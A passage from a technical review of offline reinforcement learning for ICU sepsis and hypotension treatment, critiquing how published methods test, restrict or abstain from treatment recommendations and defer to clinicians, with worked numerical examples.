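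The policy recommends the action with the highest expected value. Liu and colleagues then compare the other actions with it, using a one-sided rank test at the 99% level, corrected for multiple comparisons. They reject actions that score significantly lower, mark actions that no clinician took in that state as unobserved, and accept the rest. In the state one patient reached four hours after admission, the policy recommended 500 to 960 mL of fluid over the next four hours and no vasopressor.

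The chart shows a patient's actual doses over 72 hours against colored bands for the three categories. Each fluid level can be combined with six vasopressor levels, and the chart colors the fluid level according to the combination with the lowest p-value. A fluid volume may therefore appear as rejected even though the test accepts it with a different vasopressor dose.

By this test, 69.9% of the clinicians' actions were significantly worse than the recommended one. Liu and colleagues also tried a reward with intermediate points, added when a patient's predicted risk of death fell over a four-hour block and subtracted when it rose. With this reward, the share of rejected actions fell to 64.0%, and the average recommended fluid volume fell from 485 to 419 mL. For at least 5.9% of the decisions, then, whether the test rejected the clinician's action depended on how the researchers scored the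 outcome. The 99% confidence level does not account for this uncertainty.

### How the number of resamples affects the verdict

The test behind a finding that doctors chose badly in seven out of ten decisions needs close examination. A rank test checks whether one group of independent measurements tends to be higher than another. Here the measurements are the 100 bootstrap Q-values for each action, which all come from resampling the same patient records. Their spread already represents the uncertainty of the estimate. Adding resamples describes that spread more precisely without reducing it, but the rank test treats each one as additional evidence, so with enough resamples any difference will be significant.

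Treatments A, B and D from the invented example in the first section show how large the effect is. Their estimated survival was 0.84 (400 cases), 0.82 (260 cases) and 0.86 (six cases), and an ordinary test finds no significant difference between any two of them. If the bootstrap values follow normal distributions with the matching standard errors, the rank test typically gives the z-scores in the table. A z-score must exceed about 3.4 for rejection at the 99% level after correcting for 29 comparisons.

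| Resamples | Is B worse than A? | Is A worse than D? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9, accept B | 0.4, accept A |
| 100 | 6.0, reject B | 1.4, accept A |
| 1,000 | 19.1, reject B | 4.3, reject A |

All three rows use the same patients. In the last row, the test rejects a treatment given to 400 patients because its score is 0.02 lower than that of a treatment given to six.

With 100 resamples, the difference needed for rejection is only about a tenth of what it should be. The 69.9% is therefore not the share of decisions that were worse with 99% confidence. A correct test would reject fewer, but the published results are not enough to work out how many. One sounder approach is to calculate the difference between two actions within each resample and reject an action only if it is worse in nearly all of them. After correcting for 29 comparisons, "nearly all" means about 99.97%, so this would take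 thousands of resamples.

### Rarely used treatments

A treatment with few cases is usually hard to reject because its interval is wide. With 100 resamples, the rank test would reject B for trailing A by little more than 1 percentage point, but a treatment with six cases could trail by about 6 points and still pass.

Liu and colleagues see it as an advantage that clinicians get more options when the recommendation itself is doubtful. This is reasonable if the clinician knows why the list is long. But the paper also describes the accepted actions as "comparable in value" to the recommendation, and the test doesn't support that description for a treatment with few cases.

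The separate category for unobserved actions solves the problem only for treatments that no patient received. A treatment that one patient received counts as observed, but about 37% of resamples will leave that patient out, and the rest can only repeat the same outcome.

The bootstrap can also make an interval far too narrow. If all six patients who received a treatment survived, every resample contains only survivors, so in a one-step problem the interval would have zero width. In a problem with a sequence of decisions, uncertainty about later states widens the interval somewhat, but a treatment whose few patients did well by chance still gets an estimate that is too high and an interval that is too narrow.

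### Errors that resampling repeats

Resampling also reproduces any bias in the records, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They describe one bias that arises when a state mixes patients who differ in severity. In this invented state, clinicians mostly give the low dose to mildly ill patients and the high dose to severely ill ones.

| Patients | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 90 patients, 95% survive | 10 patients, 95% survive |
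| Severely ill | 10 patients, 60% survive | 90 patients, 70% survive |
| Whole state | 91.5% survive | 72.5% survive |

The low dose appears to be 19 points better, even though the high dose is at least as good for every patient. Adding more patients would narrow the confidence interval around this wrong estimate without correcting it.

To reduce the mixing, Liu and colleagues regrouped patients, giving more weight to measurements closely related to treatment, outcome and the presence of sepsis or shock, and including treatments from the previous 12 hours. In the 15 patient states with the most septic shock, patients with and without shock had received more similar vasopressor doses than under a plain grouping. This suggests that the new states captured more of the information that clinicians act on.

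Some mixing remained, and one result suggests it still mattered. In the model, the estimated value of the clinicians' treatment did not differ significantly from that of a policy of giving no vasopressors and as little fluid as possible. Septic shock makes up only a small part of the data, so the average may hide much of the harm from withholding treatment. Even so, a model that shows so little benefit from treatment is a weak basis for rejecting most of what the clinicians did.

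### Uncertainty about the model and about the outcome

A model may predict a wide range of outcomes for a patient because it has seen too few similar patients or because such patients fare very differently. More records would narrow the range only in the first case. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, measured the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Every hour, their sepsis policy chooses one of nine actions, each combining one of three fluid levels with one of three vasopressor levels.

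For each action, a neural network estimates the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only the average. The spread of this distribution measures how variable the outcome is. For patients who later died, the distribution already had two peaks 48 hours before death, with the lower one corresponding to death. To measure model uncertainty, Nanayakkara and colleagues trained 25 more networks on smaller resampled data sets and calculated how far their distributions diverged.

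As patients approached death, the outcome became more predictable, but the networks disagreed more. Nanayakkara and colleagues attribute the disagreement to such states being uncommon and to patients deteriorating in many different ways. Model uncertainty was also generally higher where data were sparse.

They combine model uncertainty with two other quantities in a preference score for each action:

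score = β × scaled Q-value + (1 − β) × clinicians' probability − λ × model uncertainty.

The clinicians' probability comes from a separate network that imitates past decisions. The user sets β (beta) between 0 and 1 to say how much the Q-value should count against clinical habit, and λ (lambda) to penalize uncertainty. Suppose that three actions have these values:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
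| Scaled Q-value | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Clinicians' probability | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With β = 1 and λ = 0, the score depends only on the Q-value, and the recommendation is X. Raising λ to 0.5 lowers the score of X to 0.25 and that of Y to 0.30, so the recommendation changes to Y. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0, Z has the highest score, 0.425.

The clinician gets one treatment for each setting, rather than a set of options or an abstention, but can see whether the recommendation changes when preferences change. Choosing λ on clinical grounds would be difficult because model uncertainty is measured as a distance between probability distributions, which has no upper limit, while the other two terms lie between 0 and 1.

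Agreement among the networks doesn't rule out confounding either. The learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Clinicians gave these patients the drugs only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues got similar results when they required a minimum share of the networks to agree on giving the drug. They attribute the gap to families often deciding to stop treatment, which the data did not include. All the networks learned from the same incomplete records, so their agreement could not reveal the omission.

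### Conformal prediction and the missing answer

Conformal prediction builds sets with a guarantee that holds even if the underlying model is poor. It normally requires cases with known answers, such as patients with confirmed diagnoses. Researchers train a model on some of these cases and set aside, say, 99 others. They score each of the 99 on how well the true diagnosis fits the model's prediction, with higher scores for worse fits. The set for a new patient contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the 90th lowest of those 99 scores.

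If the new patient comes from the same population, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the sorted list. In 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the cutoff, so the set contains the true diagnosis with at least 90% probability. A bad model makes the sets larger, but the guarantee still holds.

This method requires knowing which treatment would have been best for each patient, but treatment records show only which treatment the patient received and what happened next. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues therefore use a guess instead. They divide the records into three parts and learn an ordinary policy from the first, which supplies a guessed best treatment for each patient. They use the second part to fit a model that predicts the outcome under each treatment, and the third to calculate the scores of the guessed treatments and find the cutoff.

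A treatment's score is the best predicted outcome among the other treatments minus its own. If three hormone doses have predicted yields of 12, 11 and 7, their scores are −1, 1 and 5, and a cutoff of 1.5 keeps the first two. For every dose except the best, the score is the shortfall from the best, so a positive cutoff sets the same margin for every patient. The size of that margin depends on how much the guesses disagree with the outcome model. The score doesn't account for how many patients received each dose, so a rarely used dose with a high predicted yield is kept as easily as a common one.

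If the guesses and the outcome model almost always agree, the cutoff can be negative, which leaves the set empty for patients whose two best treatments are close together. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues interpret an empty set as leaving the whole choice to the clinician, although only two treatments may be in contention for these patients.

More seriously, both models may be wrong in the same way. Their agreement then makes the cutoff too low and the sets too small. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues therefore replace a fraction *r* of the guesses with treatments drawn at random. Random treatments usually have higher scores, so the cutoff rises and the sets grow. They prove that a large enough *r* restores the guarantee if random treatments tend to score higher than both the guessed and the truly best ones. The *r* required depends on the unknown best treatments, so no particular value below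 1 is guaranteed to work. They suggest choosing the *r* whose sets have the highest estimated value, but that value can be high even if the sets often omit the best treatment.

Coverage could be checked in simulations with four treatments, where the best one is known. With guesses from a good policy and no random replacements, the sets contained a best treatment for 97% of patients and had 1.49 members on average. When two treatments were tied for best, 72% of the sets contained both, rising to 89% with *r* = 0.1. With guesses from a poor policy, which was right for only 35% of patients, coverage was 100%, but the average set contained 3.45 of the four treatments and so ruled out very little.

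### The fertility data

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also applied the method to 18,538 cycles of ovarian stimulation for in-vitro fertilization, with six dose levels of a hormone as the treatments and follicle yield as the outcome. As they lowered *r* from 0.6 to 0.3 and then to 0, the high doses dropped out of the set while the middle ones stayed. A clinician could then choose the lowest dose in the set to reduce the risk of ovarian hyperstimulation, a complication that follicle yield does not measure.

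The order in which doses drop out may be informative, but the length of the list depends heavily on *r*. Suppose the guess is always the dose with the highest predicted yield. With six doses and *r* = 0.3, a quarter of the guesses change to a different dose. To cover 90% of all the labels, the cutoff must then admit 60% of the changed ones, so the list averages about four doses per patient. With *r* = 0.6, it averages about five, regardless of the hormone's effect. The real data also cannot show how often the lists contained the best dose, because nobody knows which dose was best.

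### Sets from confidence bounds

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues' other method is closer to that of Liu and colleagues. It finds the treatment with the highest lower confidence bound and keeps every treatment whose upper bound is at least that high. In the invented example, A has the highest lower bound, about 0.80 with 95% intervals. The method also keeps B, C and D, although D has only six cases.

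The method excludes the best treatment only if that treatment's upper bound is too low or the highest lower bound is too high. If the bounds are valid, the chance of this is at most α for each type of patient, which is a stronger guarantee than an average over all patients. But the highest lower bound is also the one most likely to be too high by chance, so Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues suggest choosing the reference treatment on separate data.

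Valid bounds are hard to obtain, and cautious ones lead to long lists of treatments. In the same simulation, bounds from a random forest left an average of 2.64 of the four treatments, compared with 1.62 for bounds from a linear model. In an application to trauma patients, the only choice was whether to give a massive transfusion, so keeping both options meant deferring to the clinician. The selected version did this for 15% of test patients.

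### Predicting outcomes instead of the best treatment

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) avoids the problem of the missing answer by predicting outcomes, which the records contain for the treatments that patients received. The method builds a set of likely outcomes for each action and chooses the action whose worst likely outcome is best. The clinician receives a single recommendation with a lower bound on its benefit, rather than a choice of treatments.

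Tests of the rule used simulated data and a randomized email campaign with 64,000 customers. Sending an email was worth 0.90 if the customer visited the website and 0.10 if not. Sending none was worth 0.25 if the customer visited and 0.40 if not. If both outcomes are likely under both actions, the worst case is 0.10 with an email and 0.25 without one, so the rule sends no email. If a visit is the only likely outcome of emailing, the worst case with an email is 0.90, so the rule sends one.

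If each treatment's set of predicted outcomes is guaranteed separately, the guarantee may not hold for the chosen treatment, because the choice depends on the sets. Suppose there are two treatments, each set misses the true outcome for 10% of patients, and every miss makes the treatment look better than it is. The rule then tends to choose the treatment with the faulty set, and up to 20% of patients could have an outcome outside the predicted set. Zheng and Jin guarantee coverage for the treatment that the rule chooses. They calibrate on past cases in which the recorded treatment matches the rule's choice, and give more weight to cases in which that treatment was unlikely. Their calibration also widens the sets when the chosen treatment is rare for the new patient's type. The scores of Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues lack this safeguard.

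On the email data, coverage stayed close to the target, and the guaranteed benefit was higher than with an earlier method that does not account for how the action affects the outcome. Random assignment ruled out confounding in that data, but in hospital records the weights correct only for the recorded reasons for choosing a treatment.

### Averages over patients and single decisions

Both conformal guarantees are averages over patients, so 90% coverage among 1,000 patients could mean 95% among 900 common cases and 45% among 100 unusual ones. Zheng and Jin's method deliberately distributes coverage unevenly, allowing misses where they raise the guaranteed benefit most.

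If the outcome were survival or death, this would probably favor healthier patients. Leaving death out of the set carries a 5% risk of missing the outcome for a patient with a 95% chance of survival, but a 40% risk for one with a 60% chance. The method would therefore tend to keep death in the sicker patient's set under every treatment. All the treatments would then have the same worst case, so the rule would have little basis for choosing between them.

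Neither conformal method handles sequences of decisions, which sepsis treatment requires. Even if the set at each decision contained a best treatment for 90% of patients, and misses were independent across decisions, only about 15% of patients would have a best treatment in all 18 sets during a three-day stay.

Liu and colleagues model sequences of decisions, but they test ordinary Q-values, so small losses can add up over a patient's stay, as they do with methods that apply a margin to such values.

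## When are there too few similar cases to make a recommendation?

A significance test keeps a rarely used treatment on the list because a handful of cases can't show that it is worse. Counting rules instead exclude a treatment until clinicians have given it to enough similar patients. If no treatment has enough cases, the clinician decides without a recommendation.

### Copying the clinicians where cases are few

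*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives the best-known counting rule. The goal is to learn a policy that, with high probability, does at least about as well as the baseline, the policy that produced the records. The method sets a minimum count N. If the baseline took an action fewer than N times in a state, the new policy must choose that action with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest Q-value among those taken at least N times in that state.

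The table applies this rule to the invented state from the first section, where clinicians made 756 decisions among treatments A to E. The percentages show how often each policy chooses each treatment.

| Treatment | Cases | Clinicians | N = 20 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 52.9% | 99.2% | 87.3% | 52.9% |
| B | 260 | 34.4% | 0% | 0% | 34.4% |
| C | 90 | 11.9% | 0% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
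| D | 6 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| E | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a minimum of 500, the policy only reproduces what clinicians already do, which amounts to abstaining. The column for 100 would be awkward to use at the bedside, because a program that followed it literally would pick treatment C at random for 12% of patients. Clinicians who chose C presumably had reasons, and a random draw would match how often they chose it but ignore which patients they chose it for. Returning the decision to the clinician allows those reasons to guide the choice.

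*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the hard cutoff with a limit on the total shift of probability away from the baseline. A shift counts more toward the limit if the estimate for that action is uncertain. If uncertainty falls with the square root of the count, changing the share of D by one percentage point counts as much as changing the share of A by about eight.

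Laroche and colleagues tested the original rule in a five-by-five grid world, where a program has to reach the opposite corner. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times with fresh data. Ordinary reinforcement learning beat the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of runs were very bad, sometimes even with large data sets. In those runs, the learned policy relied on rare actions that had turned out well once or twice by chance. With a minimum count of 20, baseline bootstrapping was safe and still came close to the best possible result on large data sets.

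The theory requires far more than 20 cases. Under the theorem, limiting the loss in this grid to 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 33 million cases per state-action pair, without counting any estimated improvement. Laroche and colleagues could find a workable minimum by trying several values in the simulator, which a hospital can't do with patients.

The method also needs to know how likely the baseline was to choose each action, but hospital records only show what clinicians did. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate these probabilities from the recorded frequencies, such as 90 out of 756 for treatment C. They prove that a guarantee still holds with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of patients grows. In their tests, using the estimate instead of the true baseline reduced performance only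 slightly.

### Decision points for low blood pressure

Baseline bootstrapping still produces a policy that covers every state. In *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) limit recommendations to "decision points", where clinicians treated similar patients differently, instead of covering every hour. Records can only help to compare treatments at these points.

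One study built a treatment policy using 15,653 intensive-care stays with hypotension (low blood pressure) from MIMIC-III, each divided into hours. The treatment options were no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or fluids and vasopressors together.

1. A classifier picks the 20 features, out of 111, that best predict which treatment clinicians gave.
2. A second model learns how much weight each feature should have in measuring similarity, again by predicting treatment. Similarity is exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the weighted distance between two patients' conditions. A similarity of at least 0.95 makes them neighbors, which means a distance of at most about 0.23.
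3. A treatment is valid for a patient's condition if at least 20 neighbors received it. A condition with two or more valid treatments is a decision point.
4. Clustering groups the decision points into regions. The algorithm splits a region if patients who received different treatments differ too much in their average measurements. It also splits a region if patients often leave it and return within three hours, because such loops would let the model postpone death forever.
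5. The reduced model drops all other hours and merges consecutive hours in one region into a single decision. Standard planning then finds the best valid treatment for each region.

This left 33 regions, few enough for intensive-care doctors to inspect one by one. In a later version, *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) considered only hours with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg and reduced 102,844 time points to 19 regions.

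Both versions learned three policies, each with a different reward, and compared them with clinicians' decisions by reweighting the records of test patients. The table gives the estimated values, with the effective sample sizes in brackets. This is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate.

| Policy | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.11 (3,884) | −0.67 (1,000) |
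| Reward for blood pressure (2021: also urine) | −0.93 (1,945) | −0.44 (771) |
| Reward for low estimated mortality | −0.94 (1,895) | −0.48 (785) |
| Reward for survival | −0.94 (1,921) | −0.30 (705) |

The sample sizes are the more convincing result. According to Zhang and colleagues, other recent attempts on the same data had effective sample sizes of a few hundred patients or fewer. Each patient's record is weighted by a product of factors, one for each decision, and every hour without a recommendation contributes a factor of 1. Making fewer recommendations keeps the weights more even, which raises the effective sample size. The 2021 version also capped the largest weights, which raises it further.

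The scores are hard to interpret. They can't be survival rates, because the reward for survival runs from 0 to 1 and all the scores are negative. The larger gain in 2022 (0.37 against 0.15) is not comparable with the smaller one, because the clinicians' own score also rose, from −1.11 to −0.67, so the patients or the scoring must have changed. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless take the larger gain as a sign that feedback from clinicians improved the policy.

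Merging hours may also make treatment look worse than it is. A patient who gets fluids in the first hour and a vasopressor in the third counts as having received both. Patients whose blood pressure stays low remain in the region longer, so clinicians have more time to add treatments, while patients who recover quickly are more likely to count as untreated.

Decision points are, by design, places where the recorded measurements fail to predict the treatment. If treatments differ only because one doctor habitually prefers fluids and another prefers vasopressors, the records come close to a natural experiment. But the comparison is biased if doctors reacted to something that nobody recorded, and such hidden reasons would matter most at decision points. Zhang and colleagues read the progress notes of 50 patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation, but found no reasons for specific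 actions.

The policy also gives no recommendation when clinicians agree or when there are too few similar cases. A patient with 500 neighbors who all received no treatment is not at a decision point, and neither is a patient with only five neighbors. Their doctors would see the same blank screen, although only the first patient's doctor could rely on a strong consensus.

### Decision Points RL

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, turned the idea into a general method, Decision Points RL, which abstains explicitly and has a proven limit on the loss. An action *a* qualifies in state *s* if

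*n*(*s*, *a*) ≥ N and Q(*s*, *a*) ≥ V(*s*).

Here *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number of recorded cases, Q(*s*, *a*) is the average outcome of patients who received *a* in state *s*, and V(*s*) is the average outcome of all patients who reached *s*. Both averages assume that clinicians make the later decisions as usual. If no action qualifies, the policy defers. In the first section, the last two rules applied to treatments A to E work this way.

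An action can qualify even if clinicians agree on it, so the policy can recommend what nearly everyone already does. If each patient passes through the state once, at least one action always matches or exceeds the clinicians' average, because an average can't exceed all the numbers that go into it. The policy therefore abstains only if every such action is rare.

Suppose 1,000 patients received a low dose and 840 of them survived, while ten received a high dose. If nine of those ten survived, the overall survival rate is 84.06%. The low dose's rate of 84% is just below that, so the policy abstains. If eight of the ten survived, the overall rate is 83.96%, and the policy recommends the low dose. One high-dose patient's outcome determines whether the doctor sees a recommendation, although the evidence about the low dose is the same in both cases.

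The rule also doesn't require any confidence that an action is better than average, so the minimum count is the only protection against chance results. If average survival is 84% and true survival under a treatment is 79%, a group of 50 treated patients will reach 84% about a quarter of the time. With 500 patients, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

#### States and neighbors

The discrete version of the method starts with a fixed list of states, keeps only those with a qualifying action, and models how patients move from one of these to the next. If a patient reaches the next decision point three blocks later, the model adds up the rewards in between and multiplies the value of that point by 0.99³ ≈ 0.97. The method then searches for the best sequence of qualifying actions, with clinicians making the decisions in between.

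Decision Points RL uses data from rarely visited states but makes no recommendations there. Suppose an early dose of fluid leads to dozens of different later conditions, each rare, but most patients who receive it survive. A method that penalizes every rare state would undervalue the dose. Decision Points RL counts how many patients received the dose and follows them to the end, so the rarity of the later conditions does not lower the dose's estimated value.

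The other version doesn't need fixed states. For a new patient, it collects all recorded conditions within a distance *r* and applies the same two tests to these neighbors. Suppose a patient has 300 neighbors, 85.2% of whom survived. Of these, 220 received no treatment (86% survived), 60 received fluids (84%) and 20 received a vasopressor (80%). With a minimum of 50, only "no treatment" qualifies, so the policy recommends it. A patient with 30 neighbors gets no recommendation. This version covers only the next decision and assumes clinicians make all later ones.

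A larger radius includes more neighbors and so allows more recommendations, but those neighbors resemble the patient less. The number of neighbors can also be misleading. In their proof, Sharma and colleagues count each patient once, but in practice they include every neighboring record to make the averages less variable. Their intensive-care training data have 28,944 recorded steps from 500 patients, or about 58 per patient. Fifty neighbors could therefore come from a few patients whose condition barely changed, and their outcomes would provide much less evidence than those of 50 separate patients.

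#### Tests in grid worlds and intensive care

The main simulated test used a ten-by-ten grid and data from a "careless expert" who acts optimally almost everywhere but picks the worst action 90% of the time in a few cells. Sharma and colleagues drew 500 random data sets and looked at the average result and the worst 5%. Decision Points RL matched the other methods on average and improved safely on the expert even in the worst runs. Raising N made the policy safer but lowered its average result, because the best action was allowed in fewer cells.

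In the same grid, baseline bootstrapping did clearly worse in its bad runs when it had to estimate the expert's probabilities. Simão and colleagues found only a small loss on other problems, so the loss from not knowing the clinicians' policy seems to depend on the problem. The careless expert also suits a method that defers, because deferring loses no performance where the expert is already optimal, and the few mistakes are so consistent that they are easy to find. Doctors' errors may be spread more thinly over many conditions.

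The intensive-care test used patients with at least seven low blood pressure readings in their first 72 hours. The 16 possible actions combined four levels of fluid with four levels of vasopressor. Sharma and colleagues trained on 500 patients and evaluated the policies on 1,000 others. With N = 50 and a radius of 10, the policy deferred in more than 95% of cases and was the only method with a higher estimated value than the clinicians.

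Sharma and colleagues argue that a doctor could review so few recommendations quickly, which is an advantage. The estimated gain is weaker evidence for the policy. Because the policy leaves 95% of decisions unchanged, its results would stay close to the clinicians' even if its recommendations for the other 5% were poor. The radius was also the one that gave the best results, and the estimate relies on a fitted model of the clinicians' behavior that Sharma and colleagues expect to be imperfect.

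A high minimum count also favors common treatments. In Zhang and colleagues' 2022 data, clinicians gave neither fluids nor vasopressors in 83% of the hours and gave both in only 2%. If the proportions are similar here, "no treatment" will reach 50 neighbors far more often than any particular combination of doses.

### What the safety bound permits

Sharma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's value falls short of the clinicians' by no more than

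V<sub>max</sub> / (1 − γ) × √(ln(C/δ) / N).

V<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible value, γ is the discount factor, and C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N cases. One example uses a scale from 0 to 1, a discount factor of 0.99, a minimum of 50 cases per pair, 2,000 such pairs and a 5% chance of error.

- The logarithm of 2,000 / 0.05 = 40,000 is about 10.6.
- Dividing by 50 gives 0.212, and the square root is 0.46. This is the possible loss from a single recommendation.
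- Dividing by 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 gives 46.

No policy can lose more than 1 on this scale, so a bound that permits a loss of 46 guarantees nothing. The theorem has N where the last line of its proof has 2N, which would lower the bound to 33, but the earlier steps of the proof support 46.

The formula still shows how the permitted loss scales. Raising the minimum from 50 cases per pair to 200 halves it from 46 to 23. Having ten times as many qualifying pairs raises the permitted loss only from 46 to 51. Reducing it to 0.05, or five percentage points of survival, would take about 42 million cases for each pair.

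It is also much tighter than the earlier bounds, which depend on the total number of states and actions. The bounds compare as follows for a sepsis problem with 750 states and 25 actions, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Bound | Permitted loss |
|---|---|
| Baseline bootstrapping (Laroche and colleagues) | about 1,850 |
| Addition if the baseline is estimated from 20,000 patients (Simão and colleagues) | about 240 |
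| Decision Points RL (Sharma and colleagues) | 46 |

Abstention can tighten the bound further, although the theorem does not account for this. The division by 0.01 allows for a loss of 0.46 at every decision, including those left to the clinician, where the policy changes nothing. If a stay has 18 decisions and the policy makes a recommendation at 5% of them, the average patient gets 0.9 recommendations, and the same argument limits the loss to about 0.41. That value is possible, but it would still allow 41 additional deaths per 100 patients.

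All these bounds also assume that the state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, but hospital records rarely contain all of it.

### What a count misses

The number of similar cases depends on how broadly "similar" is defined. ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark built from MIMIC-III, counts an action as supported if clinicians took it more than 20 times in a state. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, report that only 2,238 of its 17,825 state-action pairs meet this threshold, or about three of the 25 actions in an average state. A strict minimum excludes a good deal of ordinary care. In the benchmark's model, a patient treated the way clinicians typically treat patients has a 48% chance of receiving at least one unsupported action during the stay.

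The benchmark has to assume an outcome for the excluded actions, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. If an unsupported action works like the average supported one, a policy that picks treatments at random achieves 78% survival, about the same as clinicians. If every unsupported action leads to death, the random policy achieves 1%. We can't tell from the records which assumption is closer to the truth, which is a good reason to abstain where support is missing.

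Merging states would give more actions enough cases to pass, but each state would then mix more kinds of patients. A treatment could have 1,000 cases in a broad cluster but hardly any among patients similar to the one being treated. Alif and colleagues used simulators with known dynamics to check how much error remains among supported actions. They ranked two policies only if the ranking held across a whole range of assumptions about unsupported actions. When they estimated the effects of the supported actions from simulated records, about one ranking in ten was still wrong. They traced these errors to the estimates and to the grouping of patients into states.

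When a method counts neighbors instead of cluster members, the count depends on how it measures the distance between patients. Sharma and colleagues weighted the variables in their distance measure using earlier work with clinical experts. Mean blood pressure, lactate and urine output have a weight of 15, but creatinine, a marker of kidney function, has a weight of only 3. Two patients may therefore count as neighbors even though only one has failing kidneys, which matters because excess fluid can worsen kidney injury. Whether anyone has ever measured the patient's lactate has a weight of 10, so a doctor's decision to order a blood test can change who counts as similar.

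Zhang and colleagues learned their weights from the data by predicting treatment, so a measurement that doctors ignore gets little weight even if it strongly affects how patients respond. In the 2022 version, they acknowledge that the decision points depend strongly on which features are compared, and that a region can mix clinically distinct patients. In the two regions with the most severe hypotension, two of their three policies recommended no treatment. That recommendation was not credible, even though these regions had enough cases and clinicians disagreed about treatment.

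Brown, Raval and colleagues continued this work in *Where do doctors disagree?* with a simpler question, whether to give vasopressors. They report that the regions of disagreement stayed stable across various design choices. This is reassuring about the algorithm, but if every version lacks the same measurement, a stable region can still group patients who differ in that measurement.

Sparsity can also be measured by distance instead of a count. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) uses the average distance from a state-action pair to its ten nearest neighbors in the records. The 30% of recorded pairs with the smallest average distances form a "safe core", and pairs outside it incur a penalty during training. A hospital could instead abstain outside the core, but the core contains 30% of the recorded pairs whether there are 500 patients or 50,000. It therefore shows which cases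 are sparser than others, but not whether any of them has enough close neighbors. The treatment is also only one part of the distance, so a near neighbor may have received a different dose. Sharma and colleagues prevented this by giving the treatment a weight of 10,000.

Keeping a policy close to the data does not make its estimated benefits realistic either. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan et al., 2025) uses a "guardian" to flag poorly represented state-action pairs and keep the policy away from them. The policy never defers, and its estimated mortality in MIMIC-III is 78% lower than under the clinicians' treatment. This reduction is even larger than the implausible one implied by Tang and colleagues' estimates.

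### Abstaining when policies disagree

Some newer methods compare several policies that all fit the data instead of counting similar cases. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), which covers a single choice between two treatments, finds a set of near-optimal policies and uses their disagreements to decide when to abstain. This avoids having to define a neighbor or a minimum count. But near-optimal policies can disagree because evidence is scarce or because both treatments work equally well, and the abstention does not show which.

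*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends this approach to sequences of decisions by policies used in a new setting. One example is a sepsis policy trained in a fully equipped intensive-care unit and then used where records of exact doses are unavailable. In the basic version, the method collects candidate policies that reproduce every one of an expert's recorded decisions. It follows one of them as long as a small group of the others agrees with it, and stops permanently at the first disagreement. Choosing this group requires records of how patients' conditions developed in the new setting, but not of their treatments.

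The resulting guarantees are weak but, unlike the bounds for counting rules, still informative at realistic sample sizes. Suppose there are a million candidate policies, 20,000 patients from each setting, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error. The policy would then stop early for at most about 10% of patients in the original hospital. In the new hospital, the extra harm before stopping would be at most about 53% of the largest possible harm. The guarantee is relative to the expert the policy imitates, so the method can avoid unfamiliar situations but cannot improve on the expert's treatment.

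## How does a policy judge that the clinician would do better?

A counting rule leaves a decision to the clinician when the records contain too few similar cases, whether or not the clinician is likely to do better. Other rules estimate how well the policy and the clinician would each do, and abstain where the clinician's estimated result is better. Such a rule can abstain even in a common state if the policy performs badly there. But hospital records are a poor source for estimating how well the clinician would do.

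### Deferring now or one step later

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) applies this idea to sequences of decisions. Its method, Sequential Learning-to-Defer, starts from a finished treatment policy that another hospital wants to use but is not allowed to change, for example because of regulation. That hospital's patients may differ from those the policy learned from, and their response to treatment may change over time. The hospital therefore uses its own records only to learn when the clinician should take over.

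1. For every state, treatment and time step, the method estimates how likely each next state is. It doesn't settle on one best estimate. It draws many complete models of the patient's course (200 in the tests) from the range that fits the records.
2. It starts at the last decision and works backwards, so it already knows where it will defer later on.
3. In each state, it calculates two values in every sampled model. In one calculation the policy chooses the current treatment, and in the other the clinician does. From the next step on, both calculations follow the same mixture of policy and clinician.
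4. It subtracts a cost *c* from the clinician's value, because human attention is expensive.
5. It defers if the share of sampled models in which the clinician still comes out ahead is greater than a threshold τ (tau).

In symbols, the policy defers if

P(value if the policy decides now < value if the clinician decides now − *c*) > τ.

The two calculations differ in a single decision, so the method compares deferring now with waiting at least one more step. This lets it defer before harm occurs. In one artificial test with eight states, numbered 0 to 7, state 6 gives a reward of −5 and every other state gives a reward of 1. In states 2, 3 and 4, the fixed policy makes bad choices that raise the risk of reaching state 6. Sequential Learning-to-Defer defers to the clinician in those three states, while a version that considers only the immediate reward waits until the patient is in state 6.

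### A vote of 62 to 38

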